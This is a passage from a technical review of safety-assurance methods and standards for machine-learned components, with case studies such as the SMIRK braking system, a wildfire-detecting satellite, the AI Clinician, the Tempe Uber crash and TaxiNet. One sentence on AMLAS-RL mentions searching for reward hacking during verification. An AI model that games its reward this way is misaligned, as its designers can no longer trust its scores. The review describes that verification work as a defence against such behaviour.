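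Contracts also help when engineers connect several components, because each component's guarantee has to satisfy the next one's assumptions. If the decision component assumes at least four detections before the last moment to brake, a guarantee of 95% over pooled frames is not enough. Comparing the two contracts would reveal this before anyone drove the car.

Contracts, like York's assumptions log, will be missing any assumption that nobody thought of. SACE's Stage 1 can reduce this problem only as far as the team can describe the roads.

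### What the standards ask for at integration

In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) reviewed standards in this field and concluded that most conventional processes assume engineers can state complete, fixed requirements before a system enters service. That assumption suits a brake valve better than a detector that must handle new kinds of sign and is regularly updated. More recent standards try to deal with this problem in different ways.

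ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road-vehicle hazards that arise from the limits of a function rather than from a fault, such as a detector missing a sign behind a branch. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The manufacturer tests the known hazardous scenarios and also has to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The standard therefore leaves much of the integration question to the vehicle level, as does the 2025 version of AMLAS.

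ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It connects safety requirements for the AI to those for the vehicle and calls for an assurance argument about the AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish sooner than a full standard and must later revise, convert or withdraw.

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, covers the safety case for a whole automated vehicle. It lists topics that the safety case has to address but sets no pass mark for road tests. It calls for independent assessment and for manufacturers to use indicators from operation to check whether the claims in the safety case remain true. SACE does not give evidence from operation this role.

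The European Union Aviation Safety Agency began with guidance for machine learning that assists a person, and in 2024 extended it to systems in which people and AI work as a team. The guidance distinguishes the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, and calls for the developer to verify both. Verifying the version on the hardware resembles the platform tests in the 2025 version of AMLAS, and tests of the larger system follow. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025.

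SCSC-153B (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) sets objectives for autonomous systems in any industry, at three levels. For the stop-sign car, the detector belongs to the *computation* level, checks on its output to the *autonomy architecture* level, and stopping at the junction to the *platform* level. One architecture objective is that the system tolerates operational inputs inconsistent with the training inputs. The document also maps its objectives to those of AMLAS, which should help a team find what an AMLAS case leaves out.

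SCSC-153B does not prescribe a safety argument or a way of meeting each objective, and it describes its objectives as not yet "proven through use". The working group responsible for it released a newer version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in February 2024, so a team that relies on the AMLAS mapping should check it against that version.

### Who is responsible for what

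The table compares how the methods divide the work. "Left open" means the method assumes somebody will do the job but does not specify who.

| Method | Who derives the component requirement? | Who tests the integrated system? | Who owns the assumptions? | Who accepts the remaining risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS, 2021 | The component team, from system requirements it receives | The component team | The component team records them; system engineers answer for A1.1 | System engineers, outside AMLAS |
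| AMLAS, 2025 | The component team, from system requirements it receives | System engineers, outside AMLAS | The component team logs them; people or systems manage them in use | System engineers, outside AMLAS |
| SACE | System engineers, if they apply Stage 4 down to the component | System engineers | System engineers, until deployment | Developers, on behalf of the people exposed |
| BIG | As in SACE and AMLAS | As in SACE | As in SACE and AMLAS | Developers, with trade-offs that affected people or their representatives can accept |
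| Templates of Bloomfield and colleagues | System engineers, who must also show that it is valid | The team that builds the safety case | The team that builds the safety case, which records doubts as defeaters | Left to the regulations that apply |
| Assume-guarantee contracts | The manufacturer, in agreement with the supplier | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Outside the contract |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The manufacturer and its suppliers | The manufacturer | The manufacturer and its suppliers | The manufacturer, subject to vehicle approval |
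| UL 4600 | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, which tracks them in use | The manufacturer, after independent assessment |
| European aviation guidance | The company seeking approval | The company seeking approval | The company seeking approval, then the operator | The regulator, when it grants approval |
| SCSC-153B | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |

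## Published applications and what they did at integration

Teams that have published AMLAS safety cases have tested their models much more thoroughly than the systems around them. The most detailed public example is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in the driving simulator Pro-SiVIC. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its software, 185 gigabytes of data and complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They believe they were the first people outside the York team that developed AMLAS to apply it comprehensively, although that team gave them a workshop.

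### SMIRK's operating domain and requirements

Borg and colleagues chose a very small operating domain so that they could complete the safety case. The car drives at up to 70 kilometres per hour on a single-lane rural road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic, no dirt on the sensors and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 kilometres per hour. The safety case was still large, because AMLAS calls for 34 documents, data sets and other items.

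SMIRK works in four steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car and calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is below four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. An out-of-distribution check compares the detected object with the training images, and a few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian who flies.
4. If the object passes, the car brakes with full force.

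SMIRK's system safety requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The two hazards are missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. The team judged that a driver could usually compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could do nothing about ghost braking.

That relies on the driver to do something the driver may already have failed to do, since an emergency brake matters most when nobody has braked. However, SMIRK only assists the driver, so a pedestrian it misses is no worse off than in front of a car without the system, provided the driver hasn't come to rely on it.

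Borg and colleagues took most of their numerical requirements from earlier work. The 93% accuracy their safety case requires comes from an illustrative figure in York's 2021 guidance. They say they validated it for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests, but they do not calculate it from an acceptable rate of collisions.

### A safety check that made the detector miss more people

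The detector is YOLOv5s, a small version of a widely used network, with about 7.5 million parameters. The simulator had eight pedestrian figures and five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes. The team scripted 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with shapes, then trained the detector on three figures and one shape. Engineers from a different company verified it on 208,884 images of figures and shapes absent from its training data: a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids.

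The out-of-distribution check is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If *x* is the original with *n* pixel values and *x′* is the reconstruction, SMIRK rejects the object when

(1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)² > 0.004

The table gives the results on the verification images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
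|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was 12.8 centimetres.

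The developers had set the detector's confidence threshold to keep false positives at 0.1% on their own images. On the new figures and shapes, the rate was twice that. The check fixed this by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected people. Within 80 metres, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 210 to 2,972.

This breaks a requirement as Borg and colleagues wrote it, which allows SMIRK to miss a pedestrian in two or more frames in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. They report 2.3% as a pass because their results use a limit of 3%, and they do not explain the difference. Under the written requirements, the detector has too many false positives without the check and too many repeated misses with it.

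In the published counts, about 92% of the additional misses caused by the check involved the construction worker, and all of them occurred within 50 metres. All the figures walked the same routes, so each probably appears in about a third of the close-range pedestrian images. On that assumption, SMIRK missed the worker in about 8% of his images within 50 metres, which is over the 7% limit. The check probably rejected him because his work clothes looked unlike anything the three training figures wore.

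Borg and colleagues single out children as the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK meets its requirements for them. Yet within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in only 0.8% of images. The overall miss rate of 3.2% hides how often it missed the worker, just as a pooled miss rate can hide a stop sign that a detector never finds.

In the running system, a wrong rejection is also permanent, because the designers decided that an object rejected once stays rejected, given that each scenario contains only one object. When a car approaches a stationary pedestrian at 70 kilometres per hour, SMIRK first uses the camera at about 78 metres, a distance at which the check added no misses. At 40 kilometres per hour, it first uses the camera at about 44 metres. If the check rejects the pedestrian in that first image, SMIRK never brakes for them.

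### Two collisions that count as passes

For the system tests, Borg and colleagues identified 2,430 combinations of the pedestrian's appearance, position, speed and direction and the car's speed. They chose 25 that together contained every pair of values, and added 13 scenarios with plain shapes. Then they ran all 38 again with the numbers randomly changed by up to 10%.

In each of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK started braking as soon as the radar reported less than four seconds to collision, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. SMIRK never braked for a non-pedestrian shape. The detector took at most 52 milliseconds per image, within the limit of 100.

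In one collision, the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second (about 58 kilometres per hour). The impact speed was 15.99 metres per second.

That result is puzzling. If the pedestrian ran at 3 m/s, a car that braked at 8 m/s² from the start would have hit them at about 3.4 m/s. Something caused a delay, and the published delay measurements don't show what. They begin when the radar first reports the danger, so they would not include any delay before that report.

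Both collisions count as passes under the published criterion. The tests and the system safety requirement both require SMIRK to start braking, but neither requires the car to avoid the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues point out that some collisions are unavoidable and that reducing the impact speed is still worthwhile. But then the requirement should specify how much the car must slow down.

The system tests did not expose the problem with the construction worker either. He appeared in four of the 25 scenarios and in their four altered versions, and SMIRK braked every time. If the check wrongly rejected him in 8% of encounters, SMIRK would still brake all eight times about half the time.

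Borg and colleagues adapted the 2021 version of the Stage 6 pattern. Their top claim is that the deployed component meets its *ML* safety requirements, whereas York's is about the safety requirements allocated to it. They cite the out-of-distribution check as the monitor. When the check finds an anomaly, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control, which is safe if the anomaly is a cone on the road but not if it is a construction worker. They also keep a claim about the component's performance in operation, but describe no operating record to support it.

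Their erroneous behaviour log omits the construction worker but is still useful. It lists two groups that SMIRK detects poorly, distant children and pedestrians at the edge of the image. With the check switched on, SMIRK missed about 22% of the pedestrians at the edge. According to the log, the designers disabled the check for objects less than 10 metres away because the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range.

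### What a simulator-only safety case can support

Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Its operating environment is therefore the Pro-SiVIC simulator itself, and they don't have to claim, as York does, that the simulator represents something else. The safety case can support conclusions about SMIRK in that simulator. It is also good evidence that an outside team can follow AMLAS from beginning to end, and because it is open, other people can find errors in it.

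SMIRK's simulated tests can't support a claim about a car on a road, and some of the reasons are specific to this project. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless a script puts it there, so five plain shapes represent every animal, bin and signpost that a real detector might mistake for a person. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify such negative examples for simulated data. All pedestrians also shared one radar signature, and all the shapes shared a simplified one. Since SMIRK does nothing until the radar reports an object, more realistic signatures could change the results of the system tests.

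They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but say that data management and deployment would change the most. Those stages connect the model to the world, so a manufacturer could reuse the structure of this safety case but little of its evidence.

Other lessons would apply to a real car too. The team found it hard to agree on what a false positive was. If the detector's box overlaps the pedestrian too little, the test counts a false positive, although braking would be the right response. Borg and colleagues recommend internal training on such terms. They also had to experiment with the autoencoder's input. When it received the whole image, it could recognise nightfall or heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone. They eventually gave it only the contents of the detector's box, so it no longer monitors for those conditions.

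The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability for SMIRK, and the project removed most of the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this threatens the validity of their work. AMLAS depends on such records because showing that verification was independent requires knowing who did what.

### Fire alerts from a simulated satellite

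*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applied AMLAS to eight small satellites that would photograph the ground and check the images on board for fires. A neural network marks the burning pixels, and the satellite sends a short text alert with the location. Over a 10-megabit link, sending 30 alerts takes 0.12 seconds, compared with about eight minutes for 30 full images.

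The safety case deals with two hazards: the service misses a fire, or it sends firefighters to one that doesn't exist. Hawkins and colleagues translated three system safety requirements into requirements on the model:

| System safety requirement | ML safety requirement |
|---|---|
| Locate a fire to within 200 metres | Mark no point six or more pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire |
| Identify 95% of the active wildfires that the instrument captures | Identify 95% of fires above a standard intensity threshold |
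| Raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month | Raise no more than 52 false alarms a month |

A fourth requirement, to alert the emergency services within three hours, depends mainly on orbits and communications, so they did not allocate it to the model. SMIRK's safety case contains no comparable division of tasks between the learned component and the rest of the system.

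The requirements on the model still exclude night-time fires, low-intensity fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. A model could therefore find 95% of the fires in scope but far fewer than 95% of all active fires. The excluded fires probably include many that have just started, which an early-warning service most needs to find.

The limit on false alarms is also generous. The figure of 52 a month covers the whole United States, where the existing service detects about 5,000 fires a month. Hawkins and colleagues apply it to Oregon, which has less than 3% of the country's area. The Oregon service could therefore raise many times more false alarms per fire than the existing service used as its benchmark, and firefighters might start to ignore its alerts.

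The developers trained the model on South American images from 2018. On 1,000 labelled test images, the areas the model marked matched the real ones well, with a mean intersection over union of 0.93. They also tried the model on images of Oregon, where the service would operate, but without labels for these images they could not calculate a miss rate there.

The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* reports that, for integration, the project ran the component through a set of operational scenarios on the satellite's intended hardware, connected to a simulated environment. This hardware-in-the-loop test can't show how many real fires the satellites would miss. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a check for use in orbit, in which people on the ground compare the alerts with other fire data. This could reveal fires that the model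 missed completely, whereas it is very hard for the stop-sign car to detect signs that its model missed completely.

### When a model's actions change its next input

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. It learned to do this from hospital records through reinforcement learning. Unlike the wildfire detector, which does not affect how the fire burns, the AI Clinician would change the condition of the patient it observes.

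The hardest part of applying AMLAS was deciding what counted as safe. Paterson and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of sepsis and of the hospital setting. Doctors do not agree on the best doses, and no good simulator of a septic patient exists. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, therefore defined four decisions that the system should avoid:

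- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure;
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to a patient with high blood pressure;
- giving no fluid to a patient whose blood pressure and central venous pressure are both low, which suggests a lack of fluid;
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who has already accumulated too much.

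In 984,269 recorded decisions, human doctors made one of these choices 21,489 times, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each such choice, and the number fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' figure.

A penalty discourages a dangerous dose without forbidding it. All four decisions are defined by measurements and doses in the record, so an ordinary software rule could block them. Blocking might be too strict, because doctors make some of these choices deliberately. For example, they may raise blood pressure far above normal after certain brain haemorrhages. A rule that prompted the doctor to confirm the dose would probably be better, and it would be far easier to verify than the learned model.

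Festor and colleagues did not carry out the deployment stage. They write that testing "in the field" should follow further validation on past records. Those records are seriously limited because they contain the blood pressure that followed the doctor's dose, not the one that would have followed the AI Clinician's. They could therefore count dangerous recommendations, but they did not assess how following them would have affected the patients.

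A later experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), used 24 patient scenarios to study how AI recommendations affect what doctors prescribe. It covers the human part of the system, which the records leave out, but not the effect on patients.

The same feedback changes what integration means for any model that learns by reinforcement. Let *sₜ* be what the system observes at time *t*, and let π be its policy, the learned rule that chooses an action. Then

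*aₜ* = π(*sₜ*), and *sₜ₊₁* depends on both *sₜ* and *aₜ*

Engineers can't test a policy on stored inputs, as they can a stop-sign detector, because the policy's actions affect what it observes next. If a real vehicle's wheels slip, for example, each turn might be 5% smaller than in the simulator. After several turns, the vehicle would reach positions that the simulated one would have avoided, and the policy may respond with actions that nobody has tested. At integration, engineers therefore have to test the policy again in a loop with the real vehicle and check whole sequences of actions.

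*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning in a version called AMLAS-RL. Stage 3 produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of fixed data sets. In Stage 4, the developers record the reward function, which scores the model's behaviour during training. Verification includes a search for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through behaviour its designers did not want. In Stage 6, the error log must include the sequence of states that led to a failure.

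The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in unsafe zones. The verification team tested it from random starting positions and from positions close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the destination | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
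| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Missions that end in a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle failed two of its three requirements. The researchers recommend returning to Stage 3, so they describe Stage 6 without carrying it out. In Stage 6, they would observe complete deliveries and might add a shield, a conventional safeguard that replaces a dangerous action with a safe one.

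Stopping at that point is a success for the method, because a team that tested only random starts would have gone ahead. Even the results from random starts are weaker than they look. The requirement limits time in unsafe zones on every mission, but an average of 15.5 steps is compatible with many missions that exceed 20. A success rate of 60.8% in 500 trials is also compatible with a true rate of about 57%.

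The team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and used a verification tool to check the requirements. The published formulas swap the codes for a collision and an arrival, so as printed they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the team checked the intended properties, but a verification tool checks whatever formula it is given, even one that misstates the requirement.

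The paper also cites a 2024 safety case for the Quanser QCar, a physical research vehicle, in which researchers applied three stages of AMLAS to an existing reinforcement-learning component.

### A correct diagnosis with an incomplete map

Unlike these systems, the prostate cancer aid was already being used by clinicians. Paterson and colleagues describe one of the hazards discovered only in use, in which the system correctly classified tissue as cancerous but marked too little of it on its tissue map.

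This would pass a test that compares positive and negative results with the right answers, but a pathologist who relied on the map could underestimate the extent of the cancer. More testing against the original requirement would not have helped, because the requirement did not cover the error.

Hospitals can introduce such a tool in a way that makes surprises less dangerous. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) describes the phased use of Paige Prostate at three English National Health Service sites. Paterson and colleagues do not name the product they discuss, so this may be a different one. The study covered 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. In the second and third of its four phases, pathologists completed and locked their own reports before seeing the AI's output. They then resolved any disagreement before issuing the final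 diagnosis.

This works like a shadow deployment and prevents the AI from influencing the pathologist's first opinion. But the protocol recorded disagreements only about the whole-case diagnosis or the highest cancer grade. If the AI got both right but left half the cancer off the map, the protocol would not count this as a disagreement. A study could follow the protocol carefully and still miss the hazard that Paterson and colleagues describe, unless a pathologist noticed the incomplete map and reported it separately.

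### Tests in the real operating environment

The table compares the five applications on whether anyone tested the component's allocated requirement where the system would actually operate.

| Application | Where the most realistic test took place | Allocated requirement tested in real operation? |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Pro-SiVIC, in 76 scripted runs | Only in the sense that SMIRK is for use in Pro-SiVIC; never on a road |
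| Wildfire alerts | The intended hardware in a simulated mission | No |
| AI Clinician | Past hospital records, then an experiment with doctors | No |
| AMLAS-RL vehicle | A simulator, before Stage 6 | No |
| Prostate cancer aid | Clinical use and trials | Partly; use exposed a hazard that the original analysis had missed |

The answer for the prostate aid is only "partly" because Paterson and colleagues give no error rates from clinical use, and without those rates readers can't tell whether the aid met its requirement with real patients. Clinical use did test whether the designers had identified the right hazards, which the other four projects could not do.

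## What stays unproved between a verified model and a controlled hazard

After a team has verified its stop-sign detector, the residual gap is what it must still show before it can call the hazard controlled. Let *V* be the claim that the model meets its ML safety requirements, and *H* the claim that the car enters junctions without stopping no more often than the tolerable rate. A complete argument then has the form

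*V* and *B*₁ and … and *Bₙ* ⇒ *H*

and the gap consists of those claims *Bᵢ* that nobody has yet supported.

Model error, the rate at which the model gives wrong answers, does not measure the gap between a verified model and a controlled hazard. Even if a sign detector has a perfect test score, a wide gap remains if nobody has examined what the car does with its output. Once engineers have shown that the car stops often enough, no gap remains, even if the detector misses signs in 20% of frames. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) makes a similar distinction for an aircraft that steers by camera, searching for images that make the whole system fail and not only the vision module.

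### Five ways to fail with a verified detector

Suppose the detector has passed verification, and the car needs 55 metres to brake from 40 miles per hour on level ground. SR1 requires detection from 80 metres, but nobody considered hills when setting that distance. With the same braking force on a 10% descent, the car needs about 83 metres, so it crosses the line even though the detector met SR1.

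On another road, low sun shines straight into the camera on a few mornings each October, and the detector misses a particular sign in every frame as the car approaches it. The detector still finds signs in well over 95% of the year's frames. All-or-nothing misses like these raised the crash bound in the stopped-car example about 700-fold.

A garage then fits a new windscreen with a coating that dulls red. The camera is clean and correctly aligned, so no monitor raises an alarm, but the detector now finds signs in 80% of frames instead of 97%. The evidence depended on the old windscreen, but nobody had recorded that assumption.

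A correct output can also lead to a wrong action. Suppose a car's front bumper is two metres ahead of its camera. If the detector reports the distance from the camera to the stop line, but the decision component treats it as the distance from the bumper, the car will stop two metres over the line.

Finally, suppose the safety case relies on the driver to catch nine in ten of the stop signs the car misses. After months without a miss, the driver mostly stops watching and catches only one in ten. The car now runs nine times as many stop signs, even though the detector hasn't changed.

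Ten times as many verification images would reveal none of these faults, except perhaps the low sun.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

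The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
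| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. Those positions would have shown an object moving steadily across the road, however it was classified. The software also had no provision for pedestrians who intended to cross away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from the observed movement of someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian.

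Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The published speeds imply that the car had about 22 metres left and needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. The car could brake at about 9 m/s², but Uber had limited the software to 7 m/s². The software then delayed braking for one second, as designed, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. Because braking within Uber's limit could not prevent the crash, the software planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

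Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Within both limits, braking from the moment of recognition, without the delay, would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 miles per hour. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have been a little over 20. The best chance to save her came earlier, while the software was still detecting her and repeatedly discarding her track.

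AMLAS did not exist in 2018, and Uber's group had no corporate safety plan. If it had written a safety case with York's patterns, these failures would have broken the following claims:

| Failure | Claim |
|---|---|
| No provision for pedestrians setting out to cross away from a crosswalk | A1.1: the allocated requirements are right |
| A change of classification erased the track | G6.6 (2021): the surrounding design keeps the system safe despite wrong outputs |
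| A one-second delay, then only gradual slowing | G6.9 (2021): the system responds acceptably to what its monitoring detects |
| Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking | SACE Stage 5: the design has enough redundancy |
| The operator was not watching the road | A1.1 again, because the requirements gave credit for human oversight |

Claim G6.4 in the 2025 pattern, about managing broken assumptions, might still have held. The road was dry, the car was on a mapped route within its speed limit, Uber permitted testing at night, and the sensors reported no faults, so a monitor for the limits Uber had set would have raised no alarm.

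The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television programme and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But Uber made the operator its main protection in an emergency and gave her no alert when the one-second delay began. It had removed the second person from its cars about five months before the crash. In the 11 months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it already had evidence against relying so heavily on operators.

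Two simulations suggest that other designs would have prevented the crash. Volvo's emergency braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though Volvo assumed ideal sensors. Uber's revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That software classified her correctly and also kept an object's history when its classification changed, so the simulation can't show how much each change contributed. The NTSB report gives no test scores for the original perception models. The Tempe crash therefore involved both model error and the residual gap, and a real investigation may never fully separate the two.

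### Proof, confidence and recorded doubts

Safety engineers disagree about how an argument should treat what nobody can prove. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wants every step that divides a claim into narrower ones to be *deductive*, meaning that if the narrower claims are true, the wider one must be too. He would allow *inductive* reasoning, such as generalising from test results, only at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports a claim directly. Salay and colleagues followed this rule in ISCaP.

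"The detector finds signs in 95% of frames, so the car will stop" is not deductive. To make it so, a team has to add premises about how misses group together, how many detections the car needs and how far it takes to brake. The doubt is still there, but an assessor can now see which premise contains it. Deduction also limits how doubts accumulate:

P(conclusion false) ≤ Σ P(premiseᵢ false)

If an argument has 20 premises, each 99% certain, the doubt about its conclusion is at most 20%. With 100 such premises the limit is 100%, which gives the assessor no information.

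A deductive argument can also rest on a premise that is true but unhelpful. ISCaP assumes that every other part of the car works as designed. In Tempe, the software that erased the track and delayed the braking did work as designed. ISCaP could have covered the crash if Uber's engineers had listed "the classification keeps changing" among the hazardous error sequences. But claiming that such a list is complete requires inductive support, so Rushby's rule moves the hardest judgement to the bottom of the argument but doesn't remove it.

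Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), accept qualitative steps in the argument and look for weaknesses in its context, evidence and inferences. They want teams to keep reducing the remaining uncertainty after deployment. Bloomfield and colleagues, whose templates record doubts as defeaters, also reason informally. Salay and colleagues object that informal reasoning can leave the central step without any supporting argument. Bloomfield's templates include one example claim about the car's crash rate and another that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but they don't connect the two.

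The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby together proposed *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which combines deductive steps with side claims and recorded defeaters. This combination seems best for the stop-sign car, because the braking calculation can be deductive, but the claim that we have thought of every way a sign can be hidden needs a record of who looked, where they looked and what they found.

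Putting a number on overall confidence is less promising. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed techniques in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found little evidence that the techniques give trustworthy results, and showed that some give implausible ones.

A more basic criticism is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson of MIT made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave criticized the Nimrod safety case on similar grounds. SMIRK's developers may have made a simple mistake when they accepted a miss rate above their own written limit, but the mistake favored their argument that the system was safe.

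Defenders reply that confirmation bias also affects people who write test reports, and that an explicit argument gives critics specific claims to challenge, as SMIRK's published case does. Independent reviewers and defeaters help for the same reason, provided the reviewers gain nothing from approval. These replies are plausible but are mostly arguments, and the evidence on both sides consists largely of individual cases. A better test would give two groups of assessors the same faulty system, one with a safety case and the other with only the underlying evidence, and count the faults each group finds.

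### Closing the loop around a taxiing aircraft

Part of the gap can be calculated. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centreline of a taxiway in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within eight metres of the centreline and within 35 degrees of its direction.

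Simulating every possible camera image is impractical, so they replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divided the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three, then counted TaxiNet's answers on 11,108 labelled images. If *C*(*s*, *y*) is the number of images with true state *s* for which the network reports *y*, the estimated probability of that report is

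α(*s*, *y*) = *C*(*s*, *y*) / Σ *C*(*s*, *y′*), summed over all possible reports *y′*

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These probabilities, the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft's movement form a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. A program called PRISM then calculates the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. This fits Rushby's rule well, because the calculation is deductive and only the table relies on induction.

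An aircraft that starts straight and on the line has about a 27% chance of wrongly turning right at its first decision, mostly because TaxiNet often outputs "left" when the heading is straight. If it does, it has about a 3.7% chance of turning right again at the second decision, which would take it past the heading limit. The chance of both turns is about 1%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, which rejects an image when the network's internal values match patterns typical of large errors. The system then takes another picture, and stops after too many rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of images, and heading accuracy on those rose from 70% to 76%. The accuracy figures alone understate the guard's benefit, because the chance of exceeding the heading limit in two decisions fell from about 1% to 0.4%.

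Even 0.4% would be unacceptable for an aircraft, although the model is so coarse that the figure says little about a real one. The analysis also depends on several assumptions:

- The images are representative, and the mix of conditions never changes.
- The network's errors at one step are unrelated to those at the next, given the aircraft's position. Glare that lasts for ten steps violates this.
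- Errors that never occurred in the data are impossible. TaxiNet never reported "right" when the aircraft was heading left, but with 2,101 such images the true rate could still be about 0.14%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge the first assumption and leave relaxing it to future work. They also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited data, but left out transitions they had never observed. The interval calculation could not get beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours, while PRISM handled 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

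Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much the mix of conditions matters. TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. An equal mixture gives about 73%, which describes neither day nor night. They therefore build a separate table for each condition and join the results. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ give the chance of failure from each starting state in the first and second conditions, and *A*₁ gives the chances of passing safely from one state to another during the first, the overall chance of failure is

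*b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂

Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when the order of the conditions is unknown. They still need an expert to list the conditions and supply images for each, so the result doesn't cover a condition, such as fog, that the expert left out.

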